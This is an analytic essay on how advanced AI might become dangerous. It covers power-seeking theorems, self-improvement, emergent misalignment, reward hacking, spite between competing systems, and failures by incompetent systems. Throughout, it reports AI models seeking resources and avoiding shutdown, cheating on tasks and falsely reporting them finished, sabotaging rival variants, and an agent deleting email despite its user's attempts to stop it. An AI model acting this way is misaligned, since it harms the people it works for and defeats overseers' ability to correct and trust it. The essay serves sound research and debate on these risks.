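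In the general result, one set of futures contains a relabelled copy of a smaller set. Under certain conditions on the environment, the larger set is then at least as good a choice as the smaller for most ways of shuffling any reward function. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger, produced by swapping the rewards of matching states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the bias towards the larger set grows with the number of such matches. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

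The theorem does little to show that an agent would take things from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a γ close to 1 would accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, and they did not know when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Keeping options open can also protect property. Their results suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, since that would reduce what it could do later. The action that leads to more power is also not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of their environments, it is optimal with a probability of 1/3, against 2/3 for the alternative.

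Real systems also differ from the model in that they seldom observe the whole state of the world, and training rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner (2022) later extended the theorems to a wide range of other decision-making procedures, which weakens the objection about optimality. A bigger difficulty is that the paper assumes a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. In a footnote to a later version, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes untrue. They also caution that they have not proved superintelligent AI would seek power.

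In terms of the formula, the theorem supports the claim that having more options usually helps *G*. It offers no evidence about *w*, because under the shuffling, a reward function that protects people counts for no more than one that assigns the same rewards to states in which people suffer.

### Would a system take that much?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that defenders of the convergence thesis slide from a weak claim to a very strong one. Power may be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if getting away with it were possible, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

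The philosopher differs from a bank robber here in *w*, the weight given to harm. The objection shows that the usefulness of resources is not enough to make a system take them, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why developers would build and deploy a system with so low a *w*. It doesn't show that an indifferent system would hold back.

Slight misalignment would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. One of Thorstad's examples is a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. A catastrophe requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or one that values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the loss. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping". It can happen even when *w* is positive, as it did in the hospital example when a more capable successor could get much more out of the same machines.

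Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme in advanced systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, and it rejected the plan on sensible moral grounds. The answer is good evidence that a language model can recognise the harm, which also bears on the separate dispute over whether a clever system could misread its instructions. It is much weaker evidence about *w*, because an indifferent system also estimates *H* correctly, and condemning a hypothetical plan does not interfere with its goals.

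### Random goals and trained goals

Thorstad criticises the theorem's use of shuffled values. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make that person a robber. If blackmail and murder are also possible, most ways of shuffling the values favour some crime. But the person is no more likely to commit one, because their actual values were not drawn at random. Similarly, a system that learned its values from reasonably good training data could be reliable even if most rearrangements of those values would be terrible.

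Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could make a dangerous system harmless by giving it thousands of trivial options. A defender of the argument could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what such an agent will do, including in the original argument about shutdown.

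This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It weakens Omohundro's argument less, because he starts from a particular goal and asks what would serve it. The chess robot would still have a use for more computers.

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent system's desires are a random draw, and finds that most of Bostrom's list still doesn't follow. He assumes that the draw favours no outcome over another, treats each outcome independently, and is as likely to fall a given distance above its average as below it. In a one-off decision between any two actions, such as taking the computers or leaving them, the system is then equally likely to prefer either one.

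Gallow finds three weaker tendencies. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the system leans towards actions that leave less to chance. It also leans towards actions that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping its present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires this last tendency.

That last tendency resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation or a search for resources. Suppose a system can either take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, a system with random desires will tend to play, because playing can lead to more choices. An option can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone picking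 a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either.

No developer draws a system's goals at random, so these results matter mainly as a check on arguments meant to work without assumptions about goals. If we know that training rewarded a system for its successor's test score, we can reasonably expect it to have a goal connected with that score, and computers would help it pursue that goal. Gallow concludes that people should study what desires future systems are likely to have, if any, instead of reasoning about all possible desires.

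Training that makes a goal predictable doesn't necessarily make it safe. Turner and colleagues expected designers to try to specify good reward functions, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar extended the theory to agents that learn some goal consistent with their training rewards, and found that, under simplifying assumptions, such an agent would probably still avoid shutdown in a new situation. Several goals can fit the same training. For example, a system that never had a chance to take anyone's computers during training would have earned the same rewards with a *w* of 0 as with a *w* of 1.

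### Tasks with a definite end

Many tasks leave a system with little use for more resources. Gallow's example is a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions goals that directly oppose these drives, such as using as few resources as possible.

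In the earlier example, the chance of success cannot rise above 1, however many computers the system takes. If a system already has a 0.999 chance of success within its allotment, taking more can add at most 0.001, so a *w* just above 0.001 is enough to protect the other users. Taking computers also uses time and risks discovery. If that lowers the chance of success by 0.002, even a system with a *w* of zero stays within its allotment.

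Bostrom replies that a system with a limited goal can still have unlimited work to do. A system with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted them correctly, so it may keep building better equipment to check. With a *w* of zero, even a tiny gain in certainty can justify taking somebody's property, provided the gain outweighs the drawbacks for the system itself. Defenders of the thesis sometimes say that these drawbacks would be very small for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the system does not want, so nobody can know that its drawbacks are small without knowing what it wants. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because for most of them it isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

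The objection seems right for fetching milk. A deadline and a clear test of success give a system a reason to stop that does not depend on its concern for others. Developers could build more systems this way by limiting the time and effort that a task rewards. This is much harder for the work that laboratories most want to automate, such as discovering drugs or building a successor system, because a system can always look for a better drug or a better successor.

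### What self-improvement strengthens

Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent means both include self-improvement. A better algorithm helps with everything a system does afterwards, so a system with almost any long-term goal has some reason to look for one, even if nobody built it to improve itself. Omohundro argued in 2008 that barriers would not prevent this. If engineers locked a system's code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they made it strongly averse to changing its own code, it might build another program to run the changed version.

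By 2014, Omohundro was less fatalistic. In slides for a talk that year, he noted that mathematics, physics and cryptography limit even a superintelligence. He also listed restrictions that developers might be able to guarantee mathematically, including specified hardware, specified resources and limited self-improvement. Like the lock on the hospital's machines, such restrictions would work at any value of *w*.

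Self-improvement strengthens several of the five conditions. The goal of building a better successor has no natural end. Extra computers are also unusually useful for it, because AI research depends on experiments and labour, and in an automated laboratory both run on computers. More hardware soon wins a chess robot few extra games, but an automated laboratory with ten times as many machines can run more experiments and more copies of the system that designs them.

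A more capable system is also better at recognising and taking opportunities. MIRI notes that giving an AI ten times as much computing power sometimes just means connecting ten times as many chips, and that AI systems can redesign themselves far faster than people can. A system could therefore enter a loop in which it takes machines, uses them to become more capable, and can then take better-protected ones. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 provides some evidence of how much of this present systems can do.

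Self-improvement can also weaken a system's reasons to take resources. A system that improves its algorithms may no longer need anyone else's computers for a task with a definite end. If its chance of success within its allotment rises from 0.90 to 0.99, taking more can add at most one percentage point instead of ten. Gallow adds that a system cannot easily foresee what it will choose after enhancing its own cognition. Enhancement therefore leaves more to chance, which gives a system with random desires a slight reason to avoid it. A system might also hesitate to build a successor whose goals could differ from its own.

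None of these effects raises *w*. Better algorithms can help a system estimate more accurately the harm it is about to do, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, they need not make the system give that harm more weight.

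## How a system could come to be malicious

A malicious system needs a goal that refers to people, or to what they want, and counts their losses as gains, whereas an indifferent system needs only a goal that leaves people out. It is not obvious how a system would acquire such a malicious goal by accident.

### The small-target argument

The standard argument against expecting malice is that few possible goals are malicious. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that most simple goals would lead a powerful enough system to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us. To do something worse, the system would need a goal that singles out the outcomes people most want to avoid. A developer who tries and fails to give a system a good goal should therefore expect it to be indifferent.

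As an invented example, suppose that one in every thousand possible goals refers to what people want, and that half of those goals oppose it. Indifferent goals would then outnumber malicious ones by about 2,000 to 1.

This argument has the same weakness as the theorems about random goals. Developers often want a system that cares about people, so they aim at the small region of possible goals that also contains the malicious ones. As Yudkowsky also points out, if *V* is an exact description of human values, a system that maximises *V* is very close in design to one that maximises −*V*.

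### Deliberate design

The small-target argument applies to accidents, not to someone who deliberately tries to make a system malicious. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI can become dangerous by their cause and by whether they occur before or after people start using the system. The examples in the table are Yampolskiy's.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
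|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access sabotages the software | A hacker makes a cancer-curing system maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | The designers choose a goal that disregards human safety | The system misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People run a program they found in an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| The system itself | A self-improving "seed" develops goals of its own | The system discards its safeguards as errors of reasoning |

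Most of these routes could just as well produce an indifferent or incompetent system. Yampolskiy still considers malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety. Critics often dismiss the other dangers as side effects that good engineering may avoid, but they cannot say this about a system that somebody built to be dangerous. A malevolent designer can also deliberately include every other kind of fault, which makes such a system the hardest to defend against.

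These are good reasons to think that malevolent design would be the worst case, but they are little evidence of how often it would happen. Many of Yampolskiy's examples, such as military drones and insider-trading software, are also not malicious in the sense used here, because their makers want the harm only as a means to victory or profit.

A malicious design needs a designer who wants harm for its own sake and has the skill to cause it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that such a motive and such skill seldom go together. He points out that anyone able to release a plague is probably highly educated, with a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei worries that AI will give the skill to people who have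 only the motive.

Amodei is writing about weapons, but the same could happen with malicious AI. Anyone can download a capable model with open weights, and a few thousand training examples can change how it behaves. Making such a model improve itself at the pace of a leading laboratory would still take computing power that few lone saboteurs have.

### A reversed sign

In 2019, OpenAI researchers produced the opposite of what they wanted by accident. They were training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes. People rated samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and training pushed the language model towards text with a high predicted rating. A penalty for straying from natural language kept the text readable. If *r* is the predicted rating, *K* the distance from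 natural language and β the size of the penalty, training maximised

*r* − β × *K*.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of this reward. That change alone would have made the reward −*r* + β × *K*, which favours text far from natural language, so the model would have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model maximised −*r* − β × *K* and learned to write fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. Because the instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt production.

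This model had no plans and hurt nobody, so it is a poor example of malice. But it shows how an accident could produce a very specific bad outcome, because the instructions had already identified what people wanted least.

The formula *U* = *G* − *w* × *H* shows why this error is more dangerous in a caring system than in an indifferent one. Suppose a plan wrecks the hospital's machines and gains the system nothing, with *G* at 0 and *H* at 8. A system with a *w* of 1 scores the plan at −8 and would not choose it. If an error reverses the sign of *U*, the score becomes 8. An indifferent system, with a *w* of 0, scores the plan at 0 both before and after the error.

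A reversed sign is also easy to notice. Anyone who read a page of the 2019 model's output would have seen that something was wrong, so ordinary testing should catch most such errors. Testing would not catch an error introduced afterward, such as one caused by Yampolskiy's hacker or cosmic ray. Testing might also come too late in an automated laboratory that starts the next training run before anyone reads the results of the last one.

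Yudkowsky considers protecting a system with a decoy. Its designers would define the worst possible event as the appearance of a sheet of paper bearing a certain meaningless string. If the sign of its goals were then reversed, it would fill the universe with paper rather than bring about the things people really fear. But the unreversed system would try to prevent the paper. Nobody would make such a sheet if the system's goals didn't mention one, so it would delete the entry when it built its successor. Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early system a full description of human values. People who label outcomes for it could call both death and fates worse than death "bad", so that reversing the sign would not steer the system towards the worst outcomes in particular.

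### Emergent misalignment

The designers in these cases write down a goal, or at least a reward. A language model can also develop something like a malicious character from training that includes no mention of malice.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered *emergent misalignment*, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with code that had security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends this work.

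According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code therefore produced the effect only when the context made it look like a betrayal of the user.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject, with one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on each set and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested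 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to filter out, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Rates of misalignment vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite another team whose model, with only 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying almost entirely coherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) found a clear effect in only one of six smaller models, where the rate was 18%. It attributes the low rates to ordinary chat conversations that the researchers had mixed into the training data. When Wang and colleagues diluted the bad data, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code was wrong.

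Recommending a bank robbery to a stranger gains the model nothing, which partly fits the first test for malice. But the test also requires that the system expect the harm to be real, and the model was answering a questionnaire. Some of its answers read like jokes. Wang and colleagues also count promoting illegal or unethical actions as misaligned, which an indifferent system might do.

### Cheating that spreads

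People supplied the harmful data in all of those experiments, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that something similar can start with reward hacking. According to Amodei's essay, the researchers trained Claude in environments that the company uses to train its real products. They told it not to cheat, but some tasks made cheating possible. The model cheated, and then began to misbehave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that the model had come to see itself as a "bad person" and acted accordingly.

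The remedy fits this explanation. Anthropic changed the instructions to ask the model to reward hack whenever it could, saying this would help the company understand its training environments. Cheating then counted as following instructions, and the wider misbehaviour went away. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that, in the same study, training the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character also eliminated the wider misalignment.

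OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A model that learns to cheat may therefore become dishonest in other ways more readily than it becomes openly malicious.

Critics object that such experiments trap a model by training it in a way that logically implies bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain the same traps, which developers recognise only afterwards, and that this experiment used real training environments. His reply is especially relevant to self-improvement because a system that writes thousands of training tasks for its successor will probably leave loopholes in some of them, and exploiting them may teach the successor more than how to get a high score.

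### Why human writing enlarges the target

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text that includes novels, court reports and quarrels on web forums. To predict what a cruel character will do next, the model needs some representation of cruelty. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pre-training teaches a model to portray many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each example in the later training is evidence about the assistant's character. Examples of slipping security holes into a customer's code are stronger evidence of malice than examples of writing insecure code on request. Marks and colleagues liken the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

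Wang and colleagues found evidence of such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning up this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, which may explain the jokes.

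*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether the harmful training created this character or whether it already existed. It extracted the relevant pattern before any harmful training. This pattern could be used to produce the misalignment, and blocking it during training prevented the misalignment from returning, at least through a second pass over the data. Random patterns served as controls.

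This evidence considerably weakens the small-target argument. Malice is rare among all possible goals because specifying it takes a long, precise description. But a model trained on human writing already contains that description, so later training only has to select it. For example, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, rewarding it for wrong answers. Broad misalignment appeared even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought.

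Yudkowsky's advice to withhold a full description of what people fear is hard to apply to a model that has read much of what people have written.

Human writing also contains indifferent characters. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning so that it mentioned hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the usual example of an indifferent AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training would have rewarded that goal, and think the model took it from stories about AI. They also cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of malign AI to the pre-training text made the assistant more malign, while adding benign ones had the opposite effect.

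How likely malice is depends largely on whether the assistant's character accounts for everything the system does. If it does, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as paranoia, megalomania or resentment, some of which are close to malice. Amodei thinks even power-seeking might arise this way, in a system that likes the idea of being an "evil mastermind" more than anything a mastermind would achieve. But if the model behind the character has its own goals, they may have nothing to do with people, and the small-target argument applies fully to them.

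Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give a model more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character it plays. Heavy self-improvement could therefore make malice less likely and indifference more likely.

### Spite from conflict

A system might also become malicious because malice is advantageous. Macé and colleagues describe several ways in which training could favour spite, one of which is that a spiteful system can negotiate better terms.

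Suppose two systems are disputing ten machines. A fight would destroy four, and each system would have an even chance of getting the remaining six, so each can expect three. If both care only about their own machines, they will accept any division that leaves each with more than three. But if one has a *w* of −1, it values each machine its rival goes without as much as a machine of its own. It values a fight at 3 + 7 = 10, because it expects to get three machines and its rival to go without seven. A settlement that gives it *x* machines also leaves its rival without those *x*, so it values the settlement at 2*x* and will refuse anything below five. A rival that knows this has to offer at least five to avoid a fight, so training that rewards the number of machines won would favour the spiteful system.

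If two systems are equally spiteful, there is a level of spite at which only an even split is as good for them as fighting. Above that level, no settlement satisfies both. Macé and colleagues therefore expect spite to make destructive conflict more likely, since it makes the harm from a fight matter less to the fighters and makes victory more attractive.

Competition could make a system malicious more directly. If developers keep only the highest-scoring of several systems, each can win by lowering the others' scores. Suppose two versions of a coding agent score 70 and 68. The second would still lose if it improved to 69, but it could win by corrupting the first one's files. Self-improvement methods that compare variants would reward such sabotage if the variants could reach each other's work. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting systems by absolute performance where possible and replacing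 zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills.

A system could also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good. Finally, a useful habit of punishing others could generalise badly. If a threat of harsh punishment always deters others, the system never carries it out in training, so training never corrects the excessive harshness.

Strategy alone could explain the behaviour in all these cases. Macé and colleagues worry that training may produce real spite instead, because spite is a simpler motive that yields the same behaviour. That is plausible, but they offer no experiments, and a wish to harm everyone is rare among people, even though their ancestors competed for a very long time.

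### Is it only a role?

If the malice in these experiments is a role, further training might easily end it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

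Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how long such a cure lasts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model realigned within about 40 examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the answers about equally long, they could misalign the model again, and they report that much of the apparent speed of the cure had also depended on length.

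Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than others had claimed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* objects that the uneven lengths came from the safe answers Rao's team generated, not from the data in the earlier studies. Matching the lengths therefore removes the apparent immunity but not the original effect. This objection seems right, and it implies that a malicious character that is easy to remove may be just as easy to bring back.

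A self-improving system might train on its own outputs, with no one supplying good examples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven methods of this kind, which reward a model for agreeing with itself, on 108 models they had built with known faults. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, though often by only a few percentage points. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, fell in just 25% and usually grew.

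Africa and Mani suggest that self-training weakens behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next and strengthens behaviour that is coherent. The malice in today's experiments appears to vary in this way, which supports the idea that it is shallow. They did not test scheming, in which a model hides its aims while working towards them, but they expect it to be coherent. A system that pursued harm patiently and consistently might therefore become more malicious by training on its own outputs.

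*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that in Anthropic's reward-hacking study, standard alignment training made the model behave safely in conversations, but the model remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The training had apparently taught it only how to behave in conversations. A laboratory that tested the model only by talking to it would have concluded that the problem was solved, and then used the model for agent tasks, where it was still misaligned.

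A system that adopts a malicious role only shallowly can still do damage while the role lasts. If it is building its successor at the time, one training run might be enough to do it.

### Why a small probability might matter

Yudkowsky uses the term *hyperexistential risk* for outcomes worse than the quick death of everyone. A malicious system might keep people alive in order to hurt them, which an indifferent one would have no reason to do. If some outcome were 100 times as bad as extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would deserve as much concern as a 10% chance of extinction. The factor of 100 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. Someone who thinks that nothing could be worse than extinction would put the factor at 1 or below, and so would have no reason on this ground to give malice special weight.

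Malice also makes a system harder to bargain with. In the earlier example, the hospital's machines were worth 10 to each system and the idle ones 9. An indifferent system will spare the hospital if somebody raises the value of the idle machines by just over 1. A system with a *w* of −1 scores the hospital's machines at 18, so the increase has to exceed 9. If harm is its only goal, as with the worst of Omohundro's categories, no improvement to the idle machines will be enough.

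Threats can draw a system that cares about people into the same danger. Yudkowsky notes that if such a system has a precise idea of the worst possible outcome, an extortionist knows exactly what to threaten it with. The extortionist need not be malicious and may only want the machines.

Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it, so developers can prevent ordinary catastrophe only by avoiding errors. Fates worse than death are much more specific outcomes, and designers may be able to keep their systems far from them. Some of the measures take little effort, such as selecting systems by absolute scores or rewording an instruction about cheating. Macé and colleagues hope that reducing spite would help even if a system's other goals turned out wrong, since a system tends to preserve whatever preferences it has. They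 are not confident that this will work, because nobody can yet predict which of the motives that form early in training will survive into the finished system.

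## Whether an incompetent system can be dangerous

Sceptics doubt that an incompetent system could cause a catastrophe. They argue that a system clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to know what people mean by "make people happy", so a system that misunderstood the instruction would be too stupid to threaten anyone.

### The dopamine drip

In the best-known example, a machine with orders to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the story is incoherent. It assumes a machine that treats its conclusions as final (the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility"), but a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short.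 Its programmers could tell it that the drip is the sort of plan a design error would produce. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care, which would mean acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it isn't.

In a longer version of the paper, Loosemore asks why the machine would dismiss such evidence only in this case. If it had done so throughout its development, it could hardly have become superintelligent.

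Loosemore complained that opponents kept restating this argument as the dilemma above, and denied ever having argued that a machine too dumb to understand friendliness is too dumb to be dangerous. Loosemore's objection was that opponents describe a machine that is grossly incoherent about human happiness but brilliant at everything else, including outwitting the people who try to unplug it, without explaining why the incoherence would stay in one domain.

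Loosemore expected self-improvement to fix the flaw, because a machine helping to redesign itself would report the contradiction and recommend a different architecture. In that architecture, many weak constraints together settle each decision, and no single goal statement is decisive. Loosemore calls this "swarm relaxation" and cites about seven billion humans as working examples.

### A machine that understands and does not care

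In 2013, the writer Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that a machine might understand perfectly well what people meant and not care. Its knowledge of the world would include what people value, but its goal would still be whatever its builders had given it.

Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the machine is trying to do what its programmers meant. If it is trying to maximise pleasure instead, it learns from their protest that they wanted something else, which it may already have known, but not that the drip would fail to maximise pleasure. The drip is then a failure of indifference rather than incompetence.

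Bensinger also distinguished the seed from the superintelligence it may become. Builders have to set the goal in an early version, before any system exists that could explain their own values to them. Telling the seed to adopt good values once it is clever enough does not solve the problem, because the builders must still specify what counts as good values. The seed only has to be good at writing better programs to start an intelligence explosion, and it can have that skill while being a poor judge of what people want.

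Loosemore's argument is strong against a superintelligence that sincerely believes people asked for a dopamine drip, but it has little force against one that knows they didn't. The question of why a system would be incompetent in only one domain is still a fair one, and evidence from language models partly addresses it.

### What language models change

Language models weaken Bensinger's point about the seed. They could interpret ordinary instructions well long before they could do much AI research, so an early version of a self-improving system could already understand what its builders mean. Developers can also use that understanding by giving a model written principles and training it on its own judgements of which answers follow them.

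The same models can understand an instruction without acting on it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long tasks that were hard to check. The models often skipped the difficult parts and reported that they had finished. When Greenblatt asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. One model ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages and reported only that the job was done.

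Loosemore's predictions have a mixed record. Neural networks resemble the swarm design more than the logical machine, and language models take context into account much as Loosemore expected. But Loosemore also expected swarm systems to be inherently stable, which is hard to reconcile with models that cheat on hard tasks and then write misleading reports about it.

### Uneven ability

A system can remain grossly incompetent in one domain if training corrects its mistakes there less often than elsewhere. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Breaking into a computer is fairly crisp, because the attempt either works or fails, while deciding whether a situation justifies the break-in is fuzzy. A laboratory that improves its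 systems by trial and error will probably make faster progress on crisp tasks, so self-improvement could widen the gap between a system's competence at crisp tasks and its competence at fuzzy ones.

In the hospital case, such a system might be skilled enough to get past the lock on the machines but still trust the out-of-date inventory. It would be more dangerous than a system that trusted the inventory but couldn't get past the lock.

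How dangerous an incompetent system could be is disputed, since seizing control of a society also takes judgement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) expects that any AI capable of taking control could also match the best human experts at alignment research, the work of making AI pursue what its developers intend. A reply on the forum LessWrong doubts this, because a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at taking power than at alignment research. Carlsmith accepts that there may be a range of ability in which AI could take control but not do alignment research at that level, though he does not treat it as the central case. Stalin is also a poor model for a system that means well but makes serious mistakes. Still, the example suggests that AI could become dangerous before it can help make its successors safe, whatever its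 *w* is.

Uneven ability might also limit the damage. A reader of Kendiukhov's *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), imagines AI programs that are good at hacking but bad at maintaining secure code. They fill the internet with scams, viruses and faulty software until it is almost unusable. The software that AI researchers depend on is full of back doors, and people go back to paper. But chip production also mostly stops, and so does large-scale AI development. Such a disaster could be enormous and still prevent a worse one by ending the AI's self-improvement.

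### Accidents where much depends on the system

An ordinary mistake can be catastrophic if enough depends on the system that makes it. Greater reliability doesn't always help, because people give a reliable system more to do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. Its successor is ten times as reliable, so people let it make a million decisions a day. Serious mistakes then increase from one every ten days to ten a day.

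*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes an accident in which two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each sets its system to answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people give the final order, but the system misinforms them and the outcome is the same. Better detectors would make this less likely, but Critch adds that the policy of deterring threats with threats is also an essential part of the cause.

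According to the newsletter *AI #157: Burn the Boats* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic used at least tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated war games against each other. The figure does not show whether the models misjudged the consequences or gave them too little weight. Models may also make moves in a game that they would refuse to make with real weapons.

The real accidents that Kendiukhov lists are far smaller. The director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it. Another agent at Meta posted an inaccurate answer without approval. An employee followed it, which temporarily exposed sensitive data to staff who weren't authorised to view it. These mistakes did limited damage because the agents controlled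 so little. Similar mistakes would matter much more if an agent were in charge of a laboratory's training runs.

### Weak defences

Kendiukhov's larger point is that even a moderately clever machine might do catastrophic harm if the civilisation that has to stop it responds badly to new technological threats. Stories about an AI takeover seldom cover this case, and usually pit a brilliant machine against a reasonably competent civilisation.

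In one of Kendiukhov's scenarios, AI systems slightly above human level help human sympathisers develop a supervirus. The work is slow and takes many experiments, and some of it appears on public blogs. Some people worry about it but have no power, and the people in power are busy, think the concern is exaggerated or are taking part. In other scenarios, a government orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industry, or a company rejects an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs.

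The systems developing the virus have bad goals and understand what they are doing, so they are malicious or indifferent rather than incompetent in the sense used here. The humans are the incompetent ones. But the scenario undermines the assumption in the sceptics' dilemma that a system needs some fixed level of cleverness before it can threaten anyone, because the level it needs depends on how good the defenders are.

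Kendiukhov supports this with anecdotes, including the reversed reward sign at OpenAI, but does not estimate how likely the scenarios are. The anecdotes are good evidence of carelessness inside technology companies but weaker evidence of how governments would respond once many people had died.

### Slop in safety research

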